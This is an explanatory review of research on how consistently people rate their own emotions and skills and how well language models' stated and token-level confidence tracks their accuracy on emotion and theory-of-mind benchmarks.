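If annotator 3's own conversation scored 0.5, removing it would lower the average from 0.071 to zero, which breaks the limit by a wide margin. If it scored zero, removing it would raise the average by only 0.012, but annotator 3 would have failed to name any of the goals they had themselves reported. That would be the most surprising result in the case if the Q1 scores are sound, though they may not be. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the annotators ticked too few goals, but ticking just one of the six options at random would average about 0.17, and two of the three annotators scored lower than that. A problem with the form or with the coding of the answers seems at least as likely.

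The self-rating case could also affect Lubrano and colleagues' test of whether annotators do better with participants who resemble them in gender, age, education or diagnosis. The test used all 21 combinations of annotator and conversation, including the one where the annotator and the participant match on every trait because they are the same person. The strongest result, a correlation of 0.54 between having the same level of education and Binary HP Accuracy, was only just significant. The self-rating case probably had little effect, because 0.805 is close to the annotators' average. Still, a leave-one-out check was more important here than for the averages, and Lubrano and colleagues don't report one.

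### What a stronger check would need

The most obvious missing figure is how much annotator 3's accuracy varied over the other six conversations. A Binary HP score of 0.805 would stand out if their other scores all lay between 0.72 and 0.75, but not if they ranged from 0.60 to 0.85. Either range could produce an average of 0.734.

Psychologists who study single patients often face the same problem, with one unusual person and a handful of others for comparison. A common solution is a modified t-test by Crawford and Howell. *A statistical method for single sample analysis of HumanMethylation450 array data* uses it to compare one patient's DNA with a few controls, and gives the formula:

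t = (score of the single case − average of the others) ÷ (s × √((n + 1) ÷ n))

Here n is the number of other cases and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread. The more familiar approach divides the gap by s alone. *A taste for words and sounds*, a study of one person with an unusual form of synaesthesia, explains that this makes a single case look more abnormal than it is when the comparison group is small, because it treats a rough estimate of the spread as exact.

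With six other conversations, t is significant at the usual 5% level only above about 2.57 or below −2.57, which requires a gap of at least 2.78 standard deviations. Annotator 3's gap of 0.071 on Binary HP would be significant only if the standard deviation over the other six was below about 0.026. For the gap of 0.036 on Pairwise, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.013.

Scores that steady are unlikely. *Analysis*, an early results page for AttuneBench, shows that some models' overall scores vary widely between conversations, and there is no obvious reason to expect people to be more consistent. So Lubrano and colleagues are probably right that the case is not anomalous. But if the standard deviation was 0.08, annotator 3 would have needed a Binary HP score of about 0.96 on their own conversation to stand out, so the test would have missed them even if they had remembered nine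 answers out of ten.

Lubrano and colleagues also don't report how well annotators 1 and 2 did on the same conversation, though they must have those scores, since the two annotators' averages include them. Annotator 3's own conversation may have been easy or hard for everybody. If the other two also scored seven points above their usual level on it, being the participant gave annotator 3 no advantage. If they scored ten points below, the advantage was about seventeen points.

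The results published by participant suggest that A00002 was harder to predict than most. Over A00002's 41 conversations, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.713 for Binary HP, compared with 0.767 over the whole benchmark, and Mistral Large averaged 0.793 instead of 0.827. On Pairwise, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.574 instead of 0.646, and the older Opus 4.6 averaged 0.556 instead of 0.637. If annotator 3's conversation was typical of the 41, their advantage on Binary HP would be around 11 points instead of 7, and their small deficit on Pairwise would become an advantage of about 4. This adjustment is rough, because one conversation can easily differ from the same person's other forty.

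Most of all, the check needs more cases, because one conversation is too little data for any statistical method. More would be easy to collect, since annotator 3 has forty other conversations in the benchmark. If the standard deviation really is about 0.08, twenty of their own conversations and twenty of other people's would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of seven points. The result would still describe only one person, so it would be better to ask several participants to do the same.

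### What the case says about the answer key

Because annotator 3 was predicting their own answers, their accuracy also measures their consistency. Their predictions matched their earlier answers on about 80% of the yes-or-no preferences and 60% of the choices between replies. The 60% is barely above the 58% rate at which two different annotators agreed with each other, although those figures come from different sets of conversations. It is also lower than one might expect, given that annotator 3 had written one of the three replies each time.

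Such inconsistency is common in subjective ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated the same texts twice, and their second ratings had correlations of only 0.58 and 0.42 with their first. Annotator 3 may have forgotten their earlier answer, changed their mind, or treated the task as guessing a stranger's answer. The last seems less likely, since people usually recognise their own messages, but Lubrano and colleagues don't report whether annotator 3 did. They also don't report how far apart the two answers to Q3 were. A change from "mostly well-matched" to "very well-matched" would mean much less than a change to "mostly off-target".

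A model could still predict the original answers better than the participant did. Suppose annotator 3 had a settled preference in every comparison but sometimes reported the opposite, with the same probability on both occasions. For the two sets of answers to agree 60% of the time, each set would have to match the settled preferences about 72% of the time. A model that always predicted the settled preference would then score about 0.72 on Pairwise, and no model could do better on average. The same reasoning gives a limit of 0.89 for Binary HP. Compared with these limits, the best models' averages over the whole benchmark, 0.646 and 0.827, would look better than they do compared with a perfect score of 1.

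These limits are only illustrative, because the 60% comes from about twenty comparisons and has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. Annotator 3 may also be more or less consistent than other participants. But the limits show why anyone building a benchmark from participants' answers should ask some participants the same questions twice. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a Pairwise score of 0.65 is mediocre or nearly perfect.

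The case concerns one person's consistency and provides no direct evidence about whether language models can judge themselves. AttuneBench's other results can't answer that question either, because the benchmark doesn't collect the evaluated models' confidence in their predictions.

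## How well people know their own emotional skill and repeat their own ratings

Researchers rarely ask an annotator the same question twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with their own earlier labels. Over a quarter of the 56 didn't give enough detail to work out the time between the two rounds. In most of the others, annotators repeated the task in the same session, when they could easily remember their answers.

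The few studies with longer gaps suggest that the AttuneBench annotator, who matched about 80% of their own yes-or-no answers, was not unusually inconsistent.

### Labelling the same text twice

Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 50 short texts for each of four tasks, then repeat the work two weeks later. One task was to label a text positive, negative or objective. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) describes a similar experiment, in which 22 people who spoke German and English judged whether 96 comments were hateful, then did so again two to eight weeks later.

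| Task | Same answer as their earlier self | Same answer as another annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Hate speech | 74.5% | 64.2% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |

Someone answering a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin would repeat their answer half the time, so the hate-speech figure is only about halfway between chance and perfect consistency (a kappa of 0.49). People agreed with themselves only 4 to 14 points more often than with a stranger, so some of the apparent disagreement between annotators is retest noise, meaning that the same person answers differently at different times.

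People are probably more consistent than this on ordinary texts, because Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) analysed 1.6 million tweets that 83 people had labelled negative, neutral or positive, including some that the same person had labelled twice. For most of their data sets, the annotators' agreement with themselves was above 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

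A few careless people can distort such averages. One annotator labelled over 95% of the Spanish tweets, about 40,000 of them twice, with a self-agreement of only 0.244. When Mozetič and colleagues pooled the tweets with emojis from all the languages, annotators seemed to agree with one another (0.597) more than with themselves (0.544). Without the Spanish tweets, self-agreement rose to 0.720 and was higher than agreement between annotators. In the hate-speech experiment, one person repeated only 20% of their yes-or-no answers, which looks more like confusing the buttons than changing their mind.

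*Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) found that sentiment ratings became less consistent as the time between the two rounds grew from a few minutes to a few days. The hate-speech annotators showed no further decline between two weeks and eight, though 22 people are too few to rule one out.

One reader's consistency on the same text also depends on the question. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into episodes and give each episode one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The expert began episodes in much the same places each time (kappas of 0.47 to 0.73) but labelled them inconsistently (0.17 to 0.29), despite having invented the labels. This is one person on an unusual task. Still, anyone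 who retests participants on an emotion benchmark should retest every type of question, because someone who reliably reports wanting advice may not reliably report feeling hurt.

Some of the changes people make when they repeat their ratings are not random. In the second round of annotation in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, the two annotators agreed more closely with each other (a correlation of 0.68) than with their own first ratings. They may have come to understand the scale in the same way. Part of the effect is probably statistical, because the second round included many texts on which they had first disagreed widely, and extreme differences tend to shrink when people rate again.

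### What a retest says about the best possible score

The limits of 0.72 and 0.89 for the AttuneBench annotator assume that the annotator was equally likely on every question to slip, meaning to report the opposite of their settled preference. If slips cluster on certain questions, the limits are lower. Suppose Dana answers yes-or-no questions about what she wanted from a chatbot, and a month later repeats 74.5% of her answers, as the hate-speech annotators did.

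She might have a usual answer to every question and give it 85% of the time. Her two answers would then agree when both are usual or both are slips:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

The limit for a model is then 85%. At the other extreme, Dana might be completely settled on about half the questions and toss a mental coin on the rest. She would again repeat herself about 74.5% of the time, but no model could expect to beat that figure, because nobody can predict a coin. In general, if she repeats a share *a* of her answers, the limit lies in this range:

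*a* ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) ÷ 2

For ratings on a scale, the equivalent upper limit is the square root of the retest correlation. The more consistent Estonian annotator had a retest correlation of 0.58, which gives a limit of about 0.76.

All this assumes that the slips on the two occasions are independent. If Dana remembers ticking "yes" by mistake and ticks it again, she will look more consistent than she is, and the limit will come out too high. If she has changed her mind about that week, the limit may come out too low, because her original answers might have been perfectly predictable from the conversation even though she would no longer give them. A longer gap reduces the memory problem but gives people more time to change their minds, so two weeks is a compromise.

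Mozetič and colleagues propose a different limit, that a program can classify sentiment only about as well as annotators agree with each other. This worked well for Polish, where their program levelled off at 0.536, just below the annotators' agreement of 0.571. But on tweets about American stocks, the program slightly exceeded the annotators' agreement of 0.438.

Majority votes are more consistent than individual ratings because individual errors tend to cancel out. The hate-speech annotators' majority label stayed the same on 88.4% of the comments, compared with 74.5% for the average annotator's own label. A benchmark's answer key is therefore more stable on retest if it uses a majority vote than if it relies on a single participant. But the majority may be consistently wrong about what that participant felt.

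### Writers and their readers

In an example from *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023), one person wrote, "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt." Most readers thought the writer felt sad, but the writer had felt proud.

In the study this example comes from, readers correctly picked the writer's emotion from 13 options about half the time, and agreed with one another about as often. That accuracy is respectable, but the writers had set out to describe an event that caused a particular emotion, which people don't usually do when they write.

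Readers do worse at identifying writers' emotions in more natural exchanges. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), 179 people acted out customer-service problems with a human posing as a chatbot. The participants reported their own emotions, and three outsiders labelled the emotions in 838 of their messages. The outsiders agreed fairly well with one another (an alpha of 0.61) but poorly with the participants (0.21 on average).

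When the participant, an outsider or both labelled a message with gratitude, more than half the time only the outsider did. For relief, fear and admiration, only the participant chose the label over 70% of the time. Outsiders presumably saw "thank you" and ticked gratitude when the customer was just being polite. If they all rely on the same words, they will agree with one another whether or not they are right. The 0.21 also partly reflects how much participants' labels would change if they rated their own messages again, which nobody measured, so it doesn't measure misreading alone.

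Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, using 27 emotions and "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Three matched the post's writer in age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 also labelled the posts.

| Reader | Share of labels the author also gave | Share of the author's labels found | F1 (combined score) |
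|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strangers | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Different strangers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models scored higher because they identified more of the author's emotions, though they were no more accurate than similar strangers about the emotions they named. Li and colleagues recruited authors and readers from the same website but gave no author their own posts to read, so their human scores contain no self-rating cases.

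These results support using people's own reports as the answer key for questions about what they felt, since outsiders' judgments are a poor substitute. They don't show that people are good at judging how well they understand others.

### Self-rated and tested skill

In *Relating Emotional Abilities to Social Functioning* (Brackett, Rivers and colleagues, 2006), people rated themselves on the same abilities that the MSCEIT tests, but their ratings correlated only about 0.2 with their test scores. This suggests that trait questionnaires and ability tests correlate weakly not only because they ask about different things.

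The link is weaker for cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others think and feel. *Are Self-Report Cognitive Empathy Ratings Valid Proxies for Cognitive Empathy Ability?* (Murphy and Lilienfeld, 2019) combined 85 studies with more than 14,000 people. Self-ratings explained about 1% of the variation in test performance, a correlation of about 0.1.

This is a weak relationship. With a correlation of 0.2, the person with the higher self-rating would do better on the test in about 56% of randomly chosen pairs, and with a correlation of 0.1, in about 53%.

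Measurement error explains only a little of the weak correlation between self-ratings and test scores. If the questionnaire and the test each had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for error in both would raise a correlation of 0.2 to only 0.25. A better defence of self-ratings is that they describe habits. Someone who is excellent at reading faces but seldom pays attention to them would be right to give themselves a low rating.

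### Low scorers who rate themselves highly

In *Emotionally Unskilled, Unaware, and Uninterested in Learning More* (2014), Sheldon, Dunning and Ames gave EI tests to students on professional courses and asked them how well they thought they had done. The lowest scorers overestimated themselves the most. Psychologists call this the Dunning-Kruger pattern, after the two researchers who described it in 1999 for logic, grammar and humour. When told their results, the low scorers tended to dismiss the test as inaccurate or irrelevant. They were also less willing than the high scorers to buy a book about EI or pay for coaching.

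The usual explanation is that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to notice that they lack it. But Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, argued that regression to the mean, combined with people's general tendency to think they are above average, produces much the same pattern. Regression to the mean occurs whenever two measures correlate imperfectly, because people who are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other.

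The table shows the size of this effect when the correlation is 0.2. The third column is for people with no general bias, and the last is for the case where everyone adds 15 points to their estimate.

| Quarter of test-takers | Actual average percentile | Average self-estimate, no bias | Average self-estimate, 15 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 43 | 58 |
| Second | 37.5 | 48 | 63 |
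| Third | 62.5 | 52 | 67 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 57 | 72 |

In this calculation, the lowest quarter overestimate themselves by about 45 points and the highest quarter underestimate themselves by about 15, which is the classic pattern. The pattern appears even though the calculation assumes that low scorers have the same slight insight into their own skill, and the same 15-point upward bias, as everyone else.

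This objection is strong against the claim that low scorers know their own skill less well than other people know theirs. It doesn't show that self-ratings are accurate in general, because regression this large occurs only when self-ratings correlate weakly with test scores. If people knew their own skill, the lowest quarter would place themselves near the 12th percentile on average.

A better way to test whether low scorers are especially unaware of their own ability is to check whether self-estimates follow actual scores less closely at the bottom of the range than at the top. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact*, checked this with 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence and found little sign of such a difference. EI could be different, since people get less clear feedback about it than they get about their intelligence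 at school. Some of the low scorers who dismissed their results had presumably scored low through bad luck, and they were right to question the test's accuracy.

A similar problem affects ratings by colleagues. In *The impact of emotional intelligence on accuracy of self‐awareness and leadership performance*, Bratton, Dodd and Brown (2011) compared how 146 managers rated their own leadership with how 1,314 subordinates rated it. The managers who underestimated their leadership received the best performance ratings. A manager counts as an underestimator only if others rate them more highly than they rate themselves, so this group was likely to include many managers whom their staff admired, though modesty may also make for better managers.

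### Empathy in conversation

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) measured skill at comforting others more directly than tests and questionnaires do. In its "Lend an Ear" experiment, 968 Americans rated their own empathy and then held three four-minute text conversations with a language model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. A language model also scored the participants' messages, giving credit for encouraging the partner to say more, acknowledging feelings and showing understanding, and taking off points for unrequested advice, talking about oneself and brushing feelings aside.

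Self-rated empathy explained between 0% and 0.4% of the variation in these scores. Participants were hardly better at judging a conversation they had just finished. Their ratings of how much they had encouraged their partner to say more explained 2.7% of the variation in the judge's score for it, and their ratings of how well they had shown understanding explained less than 0.1%.

They also rated themselves generously. After the conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the judge model rated only 9% as having done so effectively. The size of this gap means little because it depends on how strictly the judge scored and what it counted as showing understanding. It counted paraphrasing what the partner had gone through, which plenty of kind people never do. The lack of correlation is more informative, although so many people chose the top two options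 that a correlation would have been hard to detect.

The judge model's scores did at least reflect people's judgments of empathy. When 150 other people chose the more empathic of two conversations, they picked the higher-scoring one about half the time if the scores differed by 1 point, 73% of the time if they differed by 5, and 93% of the time if they differed by 10.

Participants who got brief feedback from an AI coach improved by about one standard deviation. Evidently they could do much of what the judge wanted once the coach told them what it was. This fits Mayer and colleagues' argument that people misjudge their emotional skills because they don't know what good performance looks like.

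### When the rating has consequences

Job applicants, unlike Kumar's participants, have something to gain from a high self-rating. Lievens, Klehe and Libbrecht (2011), in *Applicant versus employee scores on self-report emotional intelligence measures*, found that applicants rated their own EI 1.12 standard deviations higher than existing employees did, which puts the average applicant above roughly 87% of the employees. They report increases of about the same size in earlier research, including studies in which the same people answered under both conditions.

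Fradera (2011), in *How much should we trust job applicant ratings*, adds that the study compared 109 applicants with 239 employees matched by department and level. The applicants rated themselves higher on all four parts of the questionnaire, especially using and regulating emotions, and their ratings varied less on most parts. They seem to have aimed for good but not suspicious scores. They may really have been more emotionally intelligent than the employees, but not by as much as their ratings differed.

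### What a fair comparison with models would need

Comparing a model's calibration on multiple-choice questions with people's poor record on trait questionnaires can't show that the model judges its own ability better, because these are different kinds of self-rating. People, too, may do much better when they only have to say how sure they are of one answer. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions, ask both for the same kind of rating and score both against the same key. If the key consists of participants' own reports, the comparison also needs an estimate of how much those reports change when participants repeat them.

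Shvets also had three families of models label the Sumerian myths ten times each. Their labels agreed with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85, far above the human expert's 0.17 to 0.29. But the expert's attempts were weeks or months apart, while each model's runs were almost simultaneous. A model in a fresh session has no access to its last answer and hasn't been affected by events in between. Its inconsistency comes mainly from randomness in how it chooses words, so Shvets treats the two sets of kappas as measuring different kinds of reliability.

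The purpose of the rating should also be the same. Volunteers in an anonymous survey have less reason to flatter themselves than job applicants do, and a model's answer may likewise depend on whether the prompt resembles a survey or a sales pitch. A question about whether the respondent is "above average" has to name the comparison group, because a model might reasonably rate itself high among people but low among other models.

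Finally, a thousand answers from one model show how that model varies from one run to the next, and are not equivalent to answers from a thousand people. Adding closely related versions of the model would do little to show whether higher self-ratings go with greater skill.

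## Whether models know which of their answers about emotions are wrong

In the studies so far, language models tend to be somewhat more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. But their confidence scores are often far too high, and they vary a lot depending on how researchers obtain them.

The nearest thing to a fair comparison with people uses questions unrelated to emotions. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the same French two-choice questions that people had answered in an earlier experiment, and both groups rated their confidence. The models were overconfident by 20 points (65.9% correct with an average confidence of 85.9%) and the people by 7 (72.2% correct with an average of 79.3%). The models' ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.573 against 0.714.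 However, the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers separated them about as well as the people's ratings did, so most of the models' useful information about their mistakes was missing from the confidence they reported.

### Three ways to obtain a model's confidence

Suppose a model reads Dana's message about cleaning the flat twice and has to say whether she mainly feels grief, relief, anger or boredom.

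Researchers can use a language model's token probabilities to estimate how confident it is in an answer. The model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then choosing one. Just before it names an emotion, it may give "grief" a probability of 0.80 and "relief" 0.12. Reading these probabilities takes little computation, but 0.80 is the chance that the model writes "grief", which may differ from the chance that "grief" is right.

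The difference matters most when the model reasons in writing first. If it has just written "so Dana is probably grieving", the word "grief" is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues had planned to score token probabilities alongside stated confidence, but concluded that the written reasoning biased the probabilities. They also had trouble getting the probabilities, and could compare the two measures for only three of their eleven models. For one of those, GPT-4o, OpenAI released probabilities for only the five most likely tokens.

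The second way is to ask the model for a number. This works with any chatbot, but models generate the number as text and tend to round it, as people do. On the life-expectancy questions of Michael and colleagues, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers. Training may also push the number up if the people who rate a model's answers prefer the ones that sound sure.

Asking models to bet on their answers instead of giving a confidence number doesn't necessarily help. Hou and colleagues had 54 models classify strings of letters and then choose a low or high wager on each answer. Of these, 37 chose the same wager every time, including some that classified the strings well.

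The third way is to ask the same question many times in separate conversations. If the model says "grief" in 16 of 20, its confidence is 80%. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it can't detect a mistake the model makes consistently. A model that always takes tidying for a sign of boredom will say "boredom" 20 times out of 20. The result also depends on how much randomness the researcher allows, because without any, the answers will nearly always agree. Wu and colleagues, who built the image model EmoCaliber, dismiss the method because it is slow and improves calibration only modestly. None of the emotion studies below used it, so its value for questions about feelings is still unclear.

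### Near-certain answers in EmoScene

The most detailed results on text come from EmoScene, a benchmark by Kotaprolu and colleagues. GPT-4o wrote its scenarios, which average 82 words, with instructions to show the emotion through actions and bodily signs without naming it. In one, Pamela finds an old photo of herself with Jason. Her heart skips a beat, her palms go clammy, and she sends him the picture with a playful note. The human annotators decided that she felt joy, surprise and trust, but a model that relied on the clammy palms would probably answer fear.

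For each scenario, the models answered eight yes-or-no questions, one per emotion. They reasoned in a few sentences, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered. Kotaprolu and colleagues also recorded the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the models answered, and used the higher one as a second measure of confidence.

They tested seven open models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters, though their discussion of confidence refers to six. The models' average token confidence ranged from 0.92 to 0.998, but only 71% to 84% of their answers were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) for this measure ran from 0.149 to 0.232 according to the text, while the table has one model slightly lower, at 0.145. These four models show the range:

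| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.149 | 0.400 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.83 | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.163 | 0.370 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.232 | 0.118 |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because the annotators found an average of only 1.77 of the eight emotions in each scenario. A program that ignored the scenario and always answered "no" would be right about 78% of the time. If it also gave its confidence as 78% every time, its ECE would be zero, so it would be better calibrated than all seven models. It would also be more accurate than two of them.

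Near-certainty about each emotion also implies high confidence about the whole scenario. If a model is 97% sure of each of eight answers and its mistakes are independent, that confidence implies it will get all eight right about 78% of the time. The seven models got all eight right in 10% to 25% of the scenarios.

Kotaprolu and colleagues don't report an AUROC, so there is no direct measure of whether the models were less sure when they were wrong. A correction they applied afterwards provides some indirect evidence. It combined each model's token probabilities with statistics on how often each emotion occurs in the benchmark and which emotions tend to occur together (anger and joy, for instance, rarely do). They then sorted the scenarios into four equal groups by the model's confidence. In the least confident group, the correction fixed a net 1.06 of the eight answers per scenario for Qwen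 2.5 7B and 1.49 for Gemma 2 2B, compared with only 0.03 and 0.05 in the most confident group.

So for these two models, low confidence was a sign of mistakes. The result is weaker evidence about high confidence, because this kind of correction can hardly change an answer given with near-total confidence, whether it is right or wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the correction changed almost nothing in any group. Both had near-total confidence in almost all their answers, including the roughly one in six that were wrong.

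### When two measures of confidence disagree

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were overconfident by their token probabilities but badly underconfident in the confidence they stated. Llama's stated confidence averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it got 84% of its answers right. Qwen's averaged 0.43, and it got 76% right.

Kotaprolu and colleagues take this as a sign that the stated confidence doesn't faithfully reflect the token probabilities. They are right, but a number that matched the probabilities would also have been wrong, in the opposite direction. For four of the seven models, the stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the token probabilities.

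The more likely explanation is that the two measures captured different things. The instructions defined a confidence of 1 as a scenario with "almost no clues about the emotion" and 5 as one where the emotion is explicit or the evidence completely clear. This scale rates how clear the evidence is, and GPT-4o had written the scenarios to avoid explicit evidence. The scale works especially badly for "no" answers, which made up nearly four-fifths of the correct answers. If nothing in the story suggests that Pamela is disgusted, a model can be quite sure that the answer is "no" and still, following the instructions, rate its confidence as 1.

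Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, asking for the probability that the answer was correct. Its average stated confidence was at least 59% on each of the six sets of questions. On logic puzzles, its average confidence was 89%, but only 34% of its answers were right. The two requests were worded so differently that the subject seems unlikely to explain why the model was less confident about emotions than about logic.

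This makes it risky to call a model overconfident or underconfident about emotions without saying how the researchers measured its confidence. It also casts doubt on the idea that a model has a single inner level of certainty that a good prompt would reveal. The token probability mostly reflects which word is likely to follow the reasoning, and the stated number is the model's reply to a particular question. Either could be a useful warning of a wrong answer, but a developer would have to test both against an answer key.

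Whether the stated number or the token probabilities are better seems to depend on the purpose. Where Michael and colleagues could compare them, the stated number was usually slightly better calibrated. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. These results are compatible because a measure can have good calibration without a good AUROC, or the reverse.

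### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can train models to state their confidence better. Wu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads images and text, by training it in three stages on images that people had labelled with emotions.

In the first stage, the model learned to reason in a fixed order, starting with the most noticeable things in the picture, then any people and the background, and finally the emotion. Another model generated the training text, and GPT-5 filtered out the bad examples.

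In the second stage, the model named the emotion in about 43,000 new images, and Wu and colleagues attached a confidence figure to each answer for it to learn from:

If the answer was right: confidence = 0.5 × (1 + *p*)

If the answer was wrong: confidence = 0.5 − *d* × *p*

Here *p* is the average probability of all the tokens in the response, and *d* is the distance between the chosen emotion and the correct one, from 0 to 0.5. Suppose an image is labeled "amusement" and *p* is 0.9. If the model chose "amusement", it was trained to state a confidence of 0.95. If it chose "contentment", at a distance of 0.1, it was trained to state 0.41. For an emotion at the maximum distance, it was trained to state 0.05. The model has no label for a new picture, so it can only learn which sorts of pictures and answers tend to go wrong.

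In the third stage, the model trained on about 14,000 more images and received a reward for each answer. Part of the reward was the logarithm of *c*, its stated confidence, if the answer was right, and the logarithm of 1 − *c* if it was wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore rises steeply with confidence, from 1.2 points at 70% to 4.6 at 99%.

Wu and colleagues first tried a reward based on the Brier score, which in theory should also encourage honest confidence, but the model stated more than 90% confidence in nearly every answer. They blame this partly on a standard training step that rescales the rewards within each group of answers and so exaggerates small differences. Neither removing that step nor changing the reward was enough alone. With both changes, the Brier score for naming emotions was 0.228, compared with 0.43 to 0.45 for the other versions.

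The next table compares the stated confidence of the original model, GPT-5, and EmoCaliber. "Familiar" images come from the same collections as the training images. "New" images, which include abstract paintings, come from other collections.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the emotion, familiar images | Qwen2.5-VL | 41% | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| | GPT-5 | 43% | 0.28 | 0.69 |
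| | EmoCaliber | 55% | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Name the emotion, new images | Qwen2.5-VL | 48% | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| | GPT-5 | 51% | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| | EmoCaliber | 50% | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Positive or negative, familiar images | Qwen2.5-VL | 77% | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| | GPT-5 | 81% | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| | EmoCaliber | 82% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

EmoCaliber was much better calibrated than the model it started from, and much better at spotting its own mistakes. When naming emotions, it was also much better calibrated than GPT-5, but barely better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-5 was better at both on the simpler task of choosing between positive and negative.

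Most of the improvement in calibration came by the end of the second stage, when the expected calibration error (ECE) for familiar images was 0.147. The third stage lowered it only to 0.136. This is encouraging for developers because the second stage is ordinary training on examples, which is much less delicate than the third. It also suggests that the original model reported around 90% confidence on a task it got right 41% of the time largely because it had never learned which confidence level to report.

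EmoCaliber's AUROC of about 0.7 is useful but modest. It means that if one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, the wrong one will have higher confidence about three times in ten. This is probably partly because people disagree about the emotion in a picture.

### Hard questions, easy questions and reasoning models

GPT-5's calibration error was 0.28 when it had to name the emotion in a familiar image and 0.03 when it only had to say whether the emotion was positive or negative. Michael and colleagues would predict this difference. Across their six sets of questions, the eleven models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but the gap depended heavily on difficulty. Confidence falls when questions get harder, but accuracy falls faster. They call this the hard-easy effect, and psychologists have known about it in people since the 1970s.

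None of the six question sets is about emotions. The closest is probably a set of reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, some of which ask what is happening between characters in a story. These questions were easy for the models, and ten of the eleven models were underconfident. OpenAI's o3 got 98% right with an average confidence of 76%. A model may therefore be underconfident on an easy multiple-choice test of emotional intelligence and far too confident when it has to pick one of 25 emotions for a photograph.

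Michael and colleagues also compared five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with six ordinary chat models. The two groups differed most clearly on the life-expectancy questions. They were about equally accurate (54% and 53%), but the reasoning models had an average confidence of 54% and the chat models 67%. The reasoning models' stated confidence also correlated much more strongly with the true odds (0.94 on average, compared with 0.48).

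However, the true odds came from public tables of American death rates, which some models had evidently memorized. A judge model found strong signs of memorization in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3, but in none from Claude Haiku 3 or GPT-4o. When Michael and colleagues kept only answers without such signs, the reasoning models were still better calibrated (an average ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.133), but fewer than 50 answers remained for three of the five models. Nobody has published comparable tables for how a particular person feels in a particular situation, so the advantage could well be smaller for emotions.

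Reasoning models also did badly on some of the other questions. In one set, which was close to a self-rating case, the researchers showed each model an answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answers came from an existing collection, and almost half were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, averaged 96% confidence, higher than any other model, including the chat models. o3 averaged 54%, which was about right. So training a model to reason doesn't always prevent overconfidence in answers it is told are its own.

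### Knowing what someone thinks and predicting what they will do

Reading emotions is part of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and feel. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,117 theory-of-mind questions from nine existing benchmarks and tested twelve models on them, but analysed confidence for only one, Jev. Jev is a "typed decision model" rather than a chatbot. It receives a list of options and returns its choice with a probability for each option, without writing any text.

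Chung and colleagues looked at the answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.90. If the numbers were well calibrated, no more than about 10% of these should be wrong. Overall 13% were, which is not far off. But the rate differed enormously between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Answers at 0.90 or above | Share of these that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ToMATO | 651 | 1.8% |
| CogToM | 1,311 | 4.3% |
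| OpenToM | 1,583 | 29.0% |
| SimpleToM | 418 | 34.9% |

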